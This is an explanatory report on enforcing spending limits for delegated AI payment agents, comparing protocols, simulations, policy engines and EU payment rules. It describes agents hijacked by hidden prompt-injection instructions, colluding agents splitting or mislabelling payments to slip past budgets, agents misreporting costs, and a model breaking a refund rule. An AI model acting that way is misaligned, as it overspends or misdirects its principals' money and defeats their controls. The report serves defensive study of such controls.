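Many designs for agents use signed permissions that one agent can pass to another. One example is the Agent Identity Protocol, described in *AIP* (Prakash, 2026). A permission lists the tools its holder may use, the most the holder may spend and when the permission expires. An agent that delegates work adds a signed block with narrower terms. In Prakash's example, an orchestrating agent with a $5.00 budget delegates $0.50 to a research agent, which delegates $0.10 to a temporary sub-agent.

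Nobody further down the chain can widen these terms. Prakash made 100 attempts to add tools, raise a budget or extend an expiry time, and the software rejected them all. But the rule compares each permission only with the one above it. An agent with $50 can sign ten permissions for $50 each, and all ten pass because none is larger than $50.

The protocol defines its budgets as "per-token authorization ceilings, not running balances", where a token is one signed permission. When an agent presents a token, the verifier confirms that the budget isn't negative but doesn't track what the agent has spent. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

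A signed permission can't keep a running total of spending because its signature covers an exact text. If a sub-agent spent $9 of its $50 and changed the figure in the permission to $41, the signature would no longer match. The issuer could sign a new permission for $41, but the sub-agent might still have a copy of the old one, which remains valid until it expires. A seller could reject that copy only by checking a record of the sub-agent's past spending, kept outside the permission.

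Agents can add the actual cost to the permission when they finish, but this step is optional. By default, agents report their own costs, and Prakash warns that a dishonest agent could report a false figure. Even honest reports arrive after the agent has spent the money.

Prakash also tested the protocol against 600 attacks of six kinds, including forged and expired permissions, and the protocol rejected all of them. None of the six kinds involved spending too much in total, so this result isn't evidence that the protocol can enforce a budget. The protocol's threat model excludes collusion between agents that stay within their permissions.

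Another protocol, MPCP, explicitly divides the work between a verifier and a "session authority." According to MPCP's *SignedBudgetAuthorization (SBA)*, the verifier compares a single payment with a signed maximum and keeps no record of earlier payments. The session authority tracks the total and issues permission for a payment only if enough of the budget is left. Many verifiers can then work at once without sharing data, but the budget holds only if every payment permission comes from an authority that has the full total.

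### Budget fields in Google's and Mastercard's protocols

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses two kinds of signed mandate. In an open mandate, the user sets conditions for purchases the agent will make later. A closed mandate authorises one particular payment. If the user isn't present, the agent signs the closed mandate itself and presents it with the user's open mandate.

Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a user who lets an agent reuse an open mandate can also set a budget for all the payments combined. Each new payment plus all earlier ones under that mandate must not exceed the budget, and whoever approves the payment must then add it to the total.

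Keeping this total is mainly the job of the credential provider, the company that supplies the agent with a card number or other means of payment. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the credential provider, and any payment network involved, to check a payment against every condition in the open mandate. They can't check the budget without knowing the total, so each has to keep it or get it from the other.

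AP2's budget rule is a comparison followed by an addition. Whoever keeps the total must do both in one step to avoid the race described earlier.

Each budget applies to one open mandate. A user who signs two mandates with budgets of $1,000 each has authorised $2,000, even if both are for the same task. The current version of AP2 also excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it does not yet cover the case of the ten sub-agents.

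AP2 protects against double spending partly by forbidding the shopping agent to create overlapping mandates until it learns that the previous attempt failed. This protection depends on the agent following the rule, but AP2 also requires implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker, so a cautious credential provider would enforce the rule itself.

Mastercard's counterpart is *Verifiable Intent*, an open-source specification. In its autonomous mode, the user sets conditions and the agent chooses the products. The payment conditions include budgets, approved payees and amount ranges, according to an IETF draft by Borthwick that proposes further conditions.

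The payment network is the natural place to keep the budget's total, because the merchant doesn't receive the budget's conditions. The software vendor AgentLair (2026) explains that the network receives the payment mandate, the merchant receives the checkout mandate, and neither gets the other's data. Mastercard wants the design to work on other payment networks too. If two networks accepted the same $100 budget and each counted only its own payments, the agent could spend $200.

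### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a shared budget in the simulation mentioned earlier, from *The Irreversibility Budget*. The simulated company has fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent has a limit of $50,000 per purchase and a limit on how many purchases it can make in a given period. The company is willing to risk losing up to $250,000 per trading day across all fifty agents.

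The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. In a normal step, each agent has a 0.05% chance of requesting a purchase. When a supplier's prices jump, the chance rises to 5% for fifty steps. On average, the fifty agents make about 24 requests in all the normal steps combined and about 125 during the burst. The median purchase is about $15,000, so most requests are well below the $50,000 cap.

The study limits losses instead of spending. A cancelled order may cost the company very little, while a signed contract may cost it the full price. If a purchase is worth v and the company can recover a fraction r of that, the loss is

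v(1 − r).

On average, the simulated company recovers 75% of the price, so it loses $5,000 on a $20,000 purchase. Many purchases lose more than the average, so charging only the average loss against the budget would be risky. The software instead charges 52% of the price, and only one purchase in twenty loses more than that. The $20,000 purchase therefore uses $10,400 of the budget.

Before any purchase, the software checks three budgets: the agent's own, the budget of the workflow (the larger job that the agent is part of) and the company's. Suppose these have $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000 left, and the agent tries to make a $10,400 purchase. The purchase fits the first two budgets but not the company's, so the software refuses it and leaves all three unchanged. If it had fitted all three, the software would have reserved $10,400 in each. The software checks and reserves in one indivisible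 step, as with the running total in the previous section.

The software, not the agent, chooses the charge. It identifies the type of purchase from the tool and service the agent is using, and looks up the charge for that type. If it can't identify the type, it applies the highest charge that might fit. An agent that attackers have taken over therefore can't reduce the charge by describing a non-refundable payment as refundable, provided the software's records are right.

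### What the shared budget prevented

The researchers ran the simulation 300 times with local checks, which apply only the purchase cap and the limit on each agent's rate of purchases. The company exceeded its loss tolerance in every run, and its average loss was 2.4 times that tolerance, or about $600,000. With the shared budget, it stayed within its tolerance in all 300 runs. They estimate with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation under the shared budget is no more than 1.3%.

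| Control | Number of agents | Average loss as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Local checks | 50 | 2.4 |
| Local checks | 200 | 9.7 |
| Local checks | 1,000 | 48 |
| Shared budget | 10 to 1,000 | About 0.48 |
| Circuit breaker, no delay | 50 | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker, 50-step delay | 50 | 2.2 |

The figure reached 48, up from 2.4 with 50 agents, because the researchers kept the tolerance at $250,000 while they increased the number of agents to 1,000. Twenty times as many agents lost twenty times as much. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept a larger loss than a company with 50. Still, the local checks were enough with ten agents, and the result shows that limits on each agent offer less protection as a company adds agents.

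The figure of 0.48 also follows from the charges. Each purchase is charged at 52% of its price, so purchases worth about $481,000 use up the $250,000 budget. The company loses about $120,000 on these purchases on average, a quarter of their value, which is 0.48 times its tolerance. The shared budget therefore prevents more purchases than the average loss alone would require, in order to protect against unusually bad runs.

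A circuit breaker stops all the agents once the company's observed losses reach the limit. Even with no delay, losses slightly exceeded the limit, because the breaker acts only after a purchase has gone through. With a delay of fifty steps, the whole burst could finish before the breaker acted, so it prevented very little. The alerts described in the previous section have the same weakness.

In another test, a group of agents cooperated to move $1.5 million by splitting it into payments below the cap. With local checks, the whole amount went through, and the company's losses reached 3.9 times its tolerance. The shared budget allowed only $459,000, no matter how finely the agents split the money, because the charge is a fixed percentage of each payment. Two payments of $20,000 use as much of the budget as one payment of $40,000.

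### Charges that are too low or too high

The shared budget can limit losses only if the charges are right. When the researchers halved every charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, even though the software's total stayed within its limit. When they made the charges four times too high, the agents could complete only 5% of the value of the purchases they requested. The researchers recommend erring on the high side, since a company soon notices that its agents can buy very little but may not notice a charge that is too low.

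Misidentifying purchases did even more damage. When colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable, they moved $1.0 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.

A sudden change in the market caused a similar failure without any dishonesty. In a simulated burst, the company could recover only 25% of a purchase instead of 75%. The average loss was 75% of the price, but the software still charged 52%, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the charge during the burst worked well only if the software reacted almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was no better than not raising the charge at all.

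An ordinary spending budget avoids most of these problems because a $9 payment uses up $9 of it, whether or not the seller would give a refund. But it treats all purchases alike, so it has to be strict enough for the worst of them. On a mixture of refundable and final purchases, charging by type let the agents complete 1.8 times as much business as a cap on the full price, and 1.7 times as much as the best single charge for all types. The second figure fell to 1.2 as the types became more similar.

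The simpler budget is probably better for the research agent, which mostly buys cheap files. A company whose agents sign long contracts has more reason to estimate losses.

The study's main limitations are that the purchases were simulated and the researchers constructed the prices and recovery rates. They acknowledge that this makes the shared budget look safer than it might be if a real company had to estimate its charges. The budget also looks more disruptive, because the simulation had no refunds to free up money. The researchers didn't test the whole process of reserving, confirming and cancelling, and they don't claim to have shown that their measure of risk is the right one. The study is good evidence that limits on each agent don't enforce a limit for the whole company, but its percentages aren't forecasts for real businesses.

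### Why agents spend at the same time

When a principal gives fifty agents small allowances, the risk that their total spending exceeds the budget on a given day depends on whether their purchases are independent. Suppose each agent spends $100 on one day in ten, for an average total of $500 a day. If the agents' spending days are random and independent, the total will exceed $1,500 less than once in a century. If they all respond to the same event, they spend $5,000 on one day in ten and nothing on the others. The average is still $500 a day, but a $1,500 budget would block most of their purchases on each day they buy.

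A company may run fifty copies of the same model with similar instructions and the same news feed, so the copies could easily act alike. To look for evidence of this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 records of agents' actions from two public collections of test tasks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. About 22% of the agents' tool calls had effects on the outside world, such as paying, refunding, deleting or sending something.

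They took 165 τ-bench tasks that agents had attempted at least three times and treated the attempts at each task as a small fleet. They compared how often attempts at the same task had the same outside effects with how often that would happen if the task made no difference. The effects matched far more often than chance could explain, and they depended mainly on the task and very little on the agent.

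AgentDojo tests whether agents follow malicious instructions that attackers hide in the material the agents read. The researchers examined 35 hidden instructions, each of which agents had met at least twenty times while working on different tasks. On average, the same instruction led to the same outside effect in 84% of the agents, and the figure was at least 48% for every instruction. This result is more worrying because one web page containing a hidden instruction could make many agents spend at once, even if the principal had given them unrelated work.

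The τ-bench result is weaker evidence about real companies. If the task is to refund a customer, separate attempts by competent agents should all lead to a refund. The researchers conclude that correlated behaviour is "the common case", but neither collection shows how often a company's agents receive the same task or read the same page. The records do support the claim that agents usually act alike when they share a context, so it would be unwise to set separate allowances as if the agents acted independently.

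### When one agent uses up the budget

A wider scope catches more overspending, but it also lets one agent's purchases block another's. If the ten sub-agents share a $50 budget, the fastest could buy five $9 files and leave only $5. The other nine then couldn't buy even one, although they had done nothing wrong.

This happened to the fifty purchasing agents. When the shared budget equaled the company's tolerance, all normal purchases before the burst went through, but only 14% of those during it did. The burst then used up the budget, and the agents could not make even ordinary purchases until the next window. Halving the budget still allowed 93% of normal purchases. Doubling it let more of the burst through, but losses exceeded the tolerance in a third of runs.

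An attacker who can't steal more than a shared budget allows could still use up or reserve all of it, which would stop every other agent from working.

Each new window restores the full budget, including for an attacker. In a test that spread an attack over three windows, resetting the budget each time let 72% of the attack through. The researchers also tried a single total for the whole period, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, and report that it either stopped work or made no difference. The nested windows described earlier have the same problem, because a long-term limit must be low enough to restrict an attack but high enough to allow for a busy week.

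Another remedy is to let a person approve extra purchases after the budget runs out. The researchers allowed up to fifty such approvals per window, because unlimited approvals would remove the budget. The approvals restored 93% of the purchases after the burst and added $75,000 to the possible losses. The researchers recorded these purchases under a separate exception instead of raising the budget, so the company could later tell the risk it had accepted from any the software had missed.

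### Sub-budgets and fair shares

A principal can also divide the shared budget. In Wang's protocol, the software reserves a sub-agent's limit out of whatever its parent has left. It also counts each of the sub-agent's payments against the parent, so an agent and all the sub-agents below it cannot together spend more than the agent's own limit. If the parent has $50 and gives one sub-agent $30, it has only $20 to give to the others. This prevents the mistake at the start of this section, because the software would reject the second $50 allowance.

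Reserved shares guarantee each sub-agent some money, but they can leave the budget unusable. If the ten sub-agents get $5 each, none can afford a $9 file, though the full $50 would buy five.

The principal can instead give each sub-agent a maximum and let the maximums add up to more than the total budget. Each of the ten might be allowed $18, enough for two files, while the software also enforces the $50 limit on their combined spending. No sub-agent can spend more than $18, but three of them could still buy five files between them before the others start.

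Whether a sub-budget guarantees anything depends on the other sub-budgets. If the total is B and the others may spend at most b₁, b₂ and so on, the remaining sub-agent can count on

B − (b₁ + b₂ + …)

if this is positive and its own maximum is at least that large. With two workflows that can each use up to 60% of a budget, each is sure of 40%. With ten sub-agents that can each use $18 of $50, nobody is sure of anything.

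The purchasing study tested sub-budgets in a case where one workflow had gone wrong and was using up the company's budget. Without sub-budgets, another workflow could complete only 48% of its purchases. When the researchers limited each workflow to 60% of the budget, that share rose to 89%, and total spending still stayed within the company's limit.

They also tried fair shares, which cap each agent at 5% of the total budget. With this cap, the colluding agents in the splitting attack could move $200,000 instead of $459,000. But twenty agents with 5% each can use up the whole budget, so fair shares are weaker against a large group. Fair shares also work only if an agent can't get another share by creating another identity.

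### One budget on several machines

A company's agents may run on many computers, which have to agree on the total. The ledger in the purchasing study took 2.6 millionths of a second to reserve and confirm a typical charge at all three levels, but the test ran on one machine and saved nothing to disk. A working system has to save its records, and machines in different places have to exchange messages, which takes much longer.

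The machines can easily avoid those messages by keeping separate totals and comparing them later, but this brings back the race from the previous section, with a delay that could last minutes or hours. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call this kind of budget "advisory" because it can reveal overspending but not prevent it.

If the machines must check a shared total before every payment, spending stays within the budget. But a machine that loses its connection must either refuse the agent's purchases until the connection returns or risk exceeding the budget.

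Giving each machine a share of the budget in advance avoids most of this. Two machines could each take $50 of the daily $100 and approve payments without contacting each other. Even if the connection fails, they can't spend more than $100 between them. But the unspent money may be split so that neither machine has enough for a payment the agent's budget would cover. If each machine buys five $9 files, each has $5 left, and neither can buy an eleventh file, although the agent still has $10. One machine would have to transfer at least $4 of its share to the other, which requires a working connection.

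## Judging single actions and judging sequences

Cross-action oversight is any control, automatic or human, that judges several actions together. The simplest form is a limit on total spending, such as the daily budget, where the engine's decision on a $9 request depends on what the agent has already spent. Per-action oversight judges actions one at a time. The $10 cap on the research agent's payments is per-action, and so is review by a person who clicks "Approve" on each purchase without looking at the earlier ones.

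The budget applies only to the day's total, so the engine treats different sets of payments alike if they add up to the same amount.

### Three mistakes that fit the budget

Suppose the research agent keeps buying the same $9 dataset because it fails to save it. It asks for a new reference number each time, so every attempt counts as a new purchase. After eleven payments the agent has spent $99, which is within the $100 budget, but the principal has only one dataset and has wasted $90.

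On another day the principal asks for data on electric bicycle sales in Germany. The agent buys a file on sales, then one on bicycle batteries, then one on battery manufacturers. Its tenth purchase is a file of production figures for lithium mines. Each file is somewhat related to the one before, and the agent spends $90 that day.

On a third day the agent has to pay $9 to each of ten approved sellers, but it sends all ten payments to the first one. The total is $90, which is what the principal owed, but the other nine sellers have not been paid.

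None of these is an aggregate violation, since the total never exceeds the limit, and the per-request check allows every payment. The first copy of the dataset was a sensible purchase, and the first seller was owed one payment, so those mistakes appear only when somebody looks at several payments together. Anyone who compared the last lithium file with the original task could object to that file alone, but a judge who compared each file only with the previous one might never object.

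The three mistakes also require different records. To prevent the duplicates, the software needs a list of the files it has already paid for, which is the kind of shallow history that Fong studied. To prevent the misdirected payments, it needs a list of debts and which ones the agent has settled. To stop the drift, it needs the original task and some way to judge relevance, which no counter can provide.

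### Whether a hard total is enough

There is a good case for relying on the total alone. The budget limits spending whatever the cause, so an agent that has a bug, misunderstands its task or follows an attacker's instructions can still spend only $100 a day. The principal chose that figure knowing that the agent might waste it. The engine doesn't consider why the agent is buying a file, so no explanation can change its decision. Programmers can test the rule thoroughly, and the principal can predict when it will refuse a payment. If the agent buys ten duplicates, the principal can find them in the receipts and fix the problem the next day. Judging patterns of payments would require another system that can make mistakes, possibly another language model.

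Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view in their survey. They point out that a principal usually gives permission in advance, and that nobody reconsiders the purpose of later payments as conditions change. They want payment systems to consider how much an agent has spent, how often it deals with others and with whom, and to tighten its limits or withdraw its permission when its behaviour starts to change.

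The best argument for this view is that a budget is permission to pursue a purpose. A principal who allows $100 for market data hasn't agreed to buy one dataset eleven times. Spending limits also wouldn't prevent a technically valid payment to someone whom sanctions or licensing rules forbid the agent to pay, a possibility Zhang and colleagues mention. A $9 payment of that kind could cost a company far more than $9.

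The survey is less convincing about budgets. It lists cumulative spending bounds among existing authorization policies but later claims that these policies don't capture cumulative spending, although a running total clearly does. It also suggests monitoring behaviour as a direction for future research but doesn't measure how well it works.

Both sides can accept a budget, but they disagree about whether a second control that checks patterns of payments is worth adding. If that control can only refuse payments the budget would have allowed, it never raises the maximum an agent can spend. Whether it is worth adding depends on how costly the errors within the budget are and how often the control blocks legitimate work.

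Let e be the share of requests that are mistakes and L the average loss from each. Let c be the share of mistakes the judge catches, f the share of good requests it refuses, and D the cost of each wrong refusal. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the judge is worth having if

e × c × L > (1 − e) × f × D.

For example, suppose 1% of requests are mistakes, and the judge catches 90% of them but also refuses 2% of good requests. Each wrong refusal costs $5 in time to sort out. If a mistake wastes $9, the judge saves about 8 cents per request and costs about 10 cents, so the principal is better off without it. If a mistake costs $500 because an important supplier goes unpaid, the judge saves $4.50 per request and still costs about 10 cents.

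With these invented figures, the judge would stop 90 mistakes and 198 good purchases in 10,000 requests, so most refusals can be wrong even when the judge is fairly accurate. The figures also show why someone buying cheap files and someone paying suppliers could reasonably disagree.

### Policies with memory in Sapien

*Sapien*, the Google policy engine, uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. The model reads only the principal's prompt and the documentation of the agent's tools. It normally finishes before the agent opens any web page or email, so instructions hidden in those can't influence the policy. Ordinary software then compares each tool call with the policy and blocks any call that doesn't fit.

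A policy describes the permitted sequences of calls and can refer to the results of earlier calls. For the prompt "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must read the invoices first. It may then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears on an invoice it has read. If the task is to refund whoever sent the principal money last week, the agent must read the list of transactions before it can pay. The recipient and the amount must both appear in the list for that week.

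A similar policy could stop the research agent from sending all ten payments to one seller, by requiring each payment to match an unpaid invoice. When a policy allows repeated calls, the software keeps a list of their results, so a rule could also search for duplicates or add up amounts. But each policy covers only one task, so an agent that works on several tasks a day would still need a separate running total for its daily budget. The researchers' published results don't include a test of a spending total.

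When a rule requires judgement, a policy can have a language model answer a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A principal could check in the same way whether a file concerns electric bicycle sales.

To test the policies, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and could fool every one of these yes-or-no checks. They looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the policies blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model that wrote them. A simple list of permitted tools blocked 83% to 87%.

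The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a collection of longer tasks in which the attacks used tools the agent needed for its work. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 65% of 212 attacks and the list of tools blocked 32%.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from memory. The list of tools ignores recipients and amounts, so rules about the details of a single call might account for some of the improvement. More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to block depended on the meaning of content, such as what a message said. The drift towards lithium mines also depends on meaning, so a policy of this sort would probably be least reliable there.

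### Rules on the order of actions in Agent-C

Sapien's policies last for one task, but a business may want the same rules to apply to every customer. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system for this. A developer writes rules about what must happen before or after a given action. For example, a shop's agent must confirm who the customer is before it opens an order.

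Agent-C keeps a trace, the complete ordered record of the agent's calls and their results, along with relevant facts from the shop's database. When the model generates a new call, the software translates the rules and the trace into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether the call would break a rule. If it would, the model has to generate another call.

One of the rules is that a refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, although its instructions contained the rule. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. A limit on total refunds might well have let this payment through, because the problem was where the money went.

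Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all the rules in 93% of ordinary retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks without Agent-C, and in 100% of both kinds of task with it. The design almost guarantees this result because Agent-C refuses any call that would break the tested rules.

The agent still finished its work, which is more informative. The share of tasks it completed within the rules rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% for the airline. However, counting only these tasks as completed favours Agent-C. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may follow written instructions more reliably.

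Rules about the order of actions work best for mistakes that a developer can predict, but nobody could list in advance every way a task might drift. The developer could require the research agent to search its saved files before every purchase and to buy only what the search doesn't find. This would prevent many duplicate purchases, though not if the agent keeps failing to save the file.

### ActWithin and payments that depart from a plan

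When a business changes a payment, the old version may still go through. New York's State Comptroller found that the public university system CUNY had paid $544 twice because someone cashed the original cheque before the university stopped it. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and studies how much an attacker could misdirect before the old payment is stopped.

In their example, a finance agent has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the four recipients and one alternative for each, but allows at most one change. The payer then changes the recipient of the 12-unit payment. For a while, the software that releases the money can't verify which version of the plan is current, and an attacker controls the agent. All the original and alternative payments have valid signatures.

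Suppose the payer caps the total paid to alternative recipients. The cap must be at least 12 units, or the agent couldn't make the legitimate change. But the other three alternative payments also add up to 12, so the attacker can send 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to each of the three wrong alternatives. All 24 units then go to the wrong recipients, although the total is what the payer planned to spend.

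ActWithin limits the number of changed payments instead. With a limit of one, the attacker can still send 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to one wrong alternative, but can't misdirect the other two payments. The loss falls from 24 units to 16.

No control with the same information could do better without blocking a legitimate plan. If the payer had changed the second recipient instead of the first, the attacker's four payments would have been correct. The software cannot distinguish these situations until it can verify the change.

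The researchers give a general formula for payments whose recipients may change but whose amounts may not. Let q be the number of changes allowed, and suppose it is at most half the number of payments. Let H be the sum of the q largest payments. Of the remaining payments, let K be the largest sum that doesn't exceed H, and let S be the sum of the q largest. The worst possible losses are

- with a money cap, H + K;
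- with a limit on the number of changes, H + S.

In the example, H is 12, K is 12 and S is 4, which gives losses of 24 and 16.

These amounts are the best case for the count limit. Zheng and colleagues prove that when a quarter of the payments may change, the limit can reduce the worst loss by at most a third, which is the reduction here, from 24 to 16. In their tests, the reductions were smaller.

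| Source of payment amounts | Reduction in the worst loss |
|---|---|
| IBM's simulated bank transactions, 16 to 64 payments | 16.23% to 16.88% |
| Constructed payment scenarios, regrouped into batches of 16 to 64 | 10.12% to 12.52% |
| The same kind of scenarios in their original form, one change allowed | 2.69% |

If all payments are the same size, the two limits perform equally well, so the research agent would gain nothing on its $9 files. None of the data came from real business changes. The researchers call the study exploratory and say they expanded the tests after earlier results showed small gains. Three of the four also list an affiliation with FluxA, apparently a payments company. These limitations don't affect the proof, but they are reasons not to expect a 17% improvement in practice.

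ActWithin still narrows the disagreement about hard totals. Its control is a counter, as simple as a budget, and doesn't judge anyone's purpose. Because it counts departures from the plan as well as money, it reduces a loss that the budget can't detect. But it needs a plan. A payroll department has one, whereas a research agent often doesn't know which files it will need until it has read the first few.

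### Recalculating from the full trace

Kurady and colleagues propose a detector that records, in order, every prompt, tool call, approval, result and retry. It checks each step and the whole sequence, and reports a compositional violation when every step passes but the sequence fails.

The detector must judge the whole history when the policy covers all of it, and it must recalculate important figures from the original records. For the research agent, this means adding up the sellers' receipts rather than relying on the agent's own summary of its spending.

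A running total enforces a simple budget with far less work than a full trace. But the principal can use a full trace to check things nobody thought to count in advance. It could reveal the duplicate datasets, the unpaid sellers and how loosely the lithium file related to the original task.

Kurady and colleagues haven't tested the detector, but they list seven ways it can fail. The examples below apply each one to the research agent.

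| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Lost records | The software deletes failed downloads, so the detector can't recognise a repeated purchase |
| Subjective rules | A language model has to decide whether lithium production is relevant to bicycle sales |
| Misread documents | The detector counts one purchase twice because it appears under two invoice numbers |
| Missing or late events | An outside payment tool doesn't report its transactions |
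| Split identities | Sub-agents pay from different accounts, and the detector adds up only one |
| Hidden information | The agent's reason for a purchase is in its memory and not in the trace |
| Cost | Storage and processing time grow as the agent makes more purchases |

Subjective rules make purpose hard to judge. If the detector and the agent use similar language models, both may classify the lithium file as relevant. Kurady and colleagues therefore want the judge to be independent of the agent and work from the text of the policy. Even then, checking a file against the original task could take nearly as much reading as choosing the file did.

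The detector also has to finish before the wallet signs the payment, because afterwards it can only help the principal recover the money or prevent the next mistake.

### Review after an amount or a number of payments

People can judge sequences too, if the software shows them several payments at once. Suppose the policy engine pauses the research agent whenever the next payment would take its unreviewed spending above $50. Five files cost $45, so the engine pauses the agent before the sixth and shows the principal a list of the first five. In a month with 111 purchases, the principal looks at 22 lists instead of approving 111 separate payments.

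If the agent has bought the same dataset five times, the principal will probably notice from the list and can stop the agent after $36 of waste instead of $90. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but require more reviews.

A spending threshold is a poor trigger for review when payments are very small. At one cent each, the agent could make 5,000 purchases before the first review, and a reviewer is unlikely to read a list that long. The engine could also pause after a set number of payments, or group the list by seller and file.

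European payment law already uses both kinds of trigger. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for strong customer authentication, in which a customer proves their identity in at least two ways, such as with a card and a PIN. Payment providers may skip this step for small payments, within limits. Article 11 sets the limits for contactless payments, and Article 16 sets lower ones for remote payments, such as online purchases.

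| Limit | Contactless payments (Article 11) | Remote payments (Article 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Each payment | €50 | €30 |
| Total since the last authentication | €150 | €100 |
| Number since the last authentication | Five | Five |

The limit on each payment always applies, but according to the European Banking Authority's answer to a bank, *Contactless payments at point of sale*, a provider may use either the limit on the total or the limit on the number of payments. A provider that counts payments could therefore let a customer spend €250 in five €50 payments before asking for a PIN, while one that adds up the amounts could allow 149 payments of €1. The EBA explains in a separate answer that the count in Article 11 covers only payments that went through.

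These figures are still in force. The EU is replacing the wider payment law, and the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

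The European rules are a useful model for when to involve a person, but not for what that person should do. Entering a PIN helps confirm who is paying. The customer doesn't have to look at the earlier payments, and the count starts again afterwards, so these rules don't limit total spending. If an agent's principal entered a code after every €150 without reviewing the payments, the code would make the account harder for a thief to use, but the agent could keep buying duplicates.

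Providers may also ask for authentication before a customer reaches the limit, if their fraud procedures call for it. This is a sensible way to combine the two views, because the fixed limit guarantees that a check happens eventually and a judge of patterns can only bring it forward. A mistaken alarm then delays the customer by a few seconds, which is much better than losing a legitimate purchase.

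### Delay, false refusals and stored data

A cumulative limit adds almost no delay, but more elaborate controls can add much more. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it, an increase of 24%. Most of the extra time went into writing the policy, so short tasks slowed proportionally more. On AgentDojo, average times ranged from 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and from 12 to 62 without it. Agent-C increased the average time from 333 to 480 seconds, or 44%, with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Human review adds however long the person takes to answer, which could be overnight.

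False refusals are harder to measure. A budget blocks useful purchases once the money runs out, as happened with the fifty purchasing agents, while Sapien can block them at any time. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without any policy, depending on the model. In one case, the policy specified the hotel as "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury".

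Sapien's blocked calls give some idea of how disruptive these errors are. In ordinary AgentDojo runs, it blocked only 54 calls in 388 task attempts, but 11 of the 20 tasks with a blocked call failed. Most of the blocked calls would have changed something, such as a scheduled payment, and the agent had no other way to make the change. On Toolathlon, Sapien blocked about two calls per task, and the agent found a permitted alternative to 84% of them within one retry. Some of the blocked calls may have been mistakes by the agent, so these figures may overstate the number of false refusals.

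ActWithin lets every approved plan finish as long as nobody has misused the agent's permissions. But an attacker who uses up the permitted changes can block the payer's own change. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure delay in a working payment system.

The controls also differ in how much stored information they need. A budget needs a total for each period, and ActWithin needs a counter as well as the signed alternatives. Sapien and Agent-C keep the results of earlier calls, which may include invoices or customers' orders, and the detector keeps nearly everything.

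Zhang and colleagues warn that payment histories reveal whom an agent deals with and when, and may allow outsiders to infer its strategy. A list of the research agent's purchases might show a competitor which market the company planned to enter, whereas knowing only that the agent had spent $99 would tell the competitor very little. The company could reduce this risk by deleting the details after a month, but it would then be unable to tell whether the agent was buying a file it had already paid for two months earlier.

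## Whether spending that passed every check was authorised

The research agent has bought twelve files for $108, and its principal wants the money back for the last one. The seller might refuse, and so might the company that provides the agent, on the ground that the principal authorised all twelve purchases. Their argument has three steps:

1. The principal authorised every payment that meets the rules in the policy engine.
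2. Each of the twelve payments met those rules.
3. Therefore, the principal authorised all twelve.

The second step is true, but the first is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent may make any one such payment, or that it may make all such payments, however many there are. An unreserved train ticket gives the first kind of permission, since a passenger may take any free seat but not all of them. The conclusion follows only if the agent has the second kind.

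Let P(x) mean that the principal permits x. At the start of the day, P(file 1) through P(file 12) are all true, because the agent could buy any one of them and stay within $100. But P(all twelve files) is false.

Permission for each payment sometimes extends to all of them. A haulage company that tells a driver to pay any toll on the route has authorised every toll, because paying one doesn't affect whether the company wants the driver to pay the next. With a budget, each purchase reduces how much the agent may still spend, so after buying eleven files it may spend only $1 more.

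The first step also assumes that the principal allows every payment the engine's rules don't block. People usually set such rules to block certain payments, and they may forbid others outside the engine. A company's fuel card works at any petrol station, but employees still aren't allowed to use it for their own cars.

### Four versions of the research agent's budget

Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another, and US payment rules borrow its concepts of actual, implied and apparent authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words and conduct. Implied authority covers acts the principal never mentioned but the job ordinarily requires. Apparent authority exists when the principal's conduct leads an outsider, such as a seller, to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal.

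Courts developed the ideas of implied and apparent authority for people, and Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, describes them as untested for AI agents. A sensible way to apply them is to ask what a human assistant would have understood from the same instructions.

If the policy engine enforces the $100 total, it should refuse the twelfth file, so the agent can overspend only if something goes wrong, such as the race between two simultaneous requests. A faulty approval doesn't raise the principal's $100 limit, so the agent had no actual authority to exceed it. The answer changes if the principal made the mistake. A principal who gives ten sub-agents $50 each, while meaning $50 for the whole task, has told each of them that it may spend $50. Each probably acted within its actual authority, even though together they spent $500.

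In another version, the $100 limit is only in the agent's written instructions. The agent still had no actual authority to buy the twelfth file, because the principal had explicitly ruled it out. Leaving the limit out of the engine may have been careless, but it doesn't cancel the instruction.

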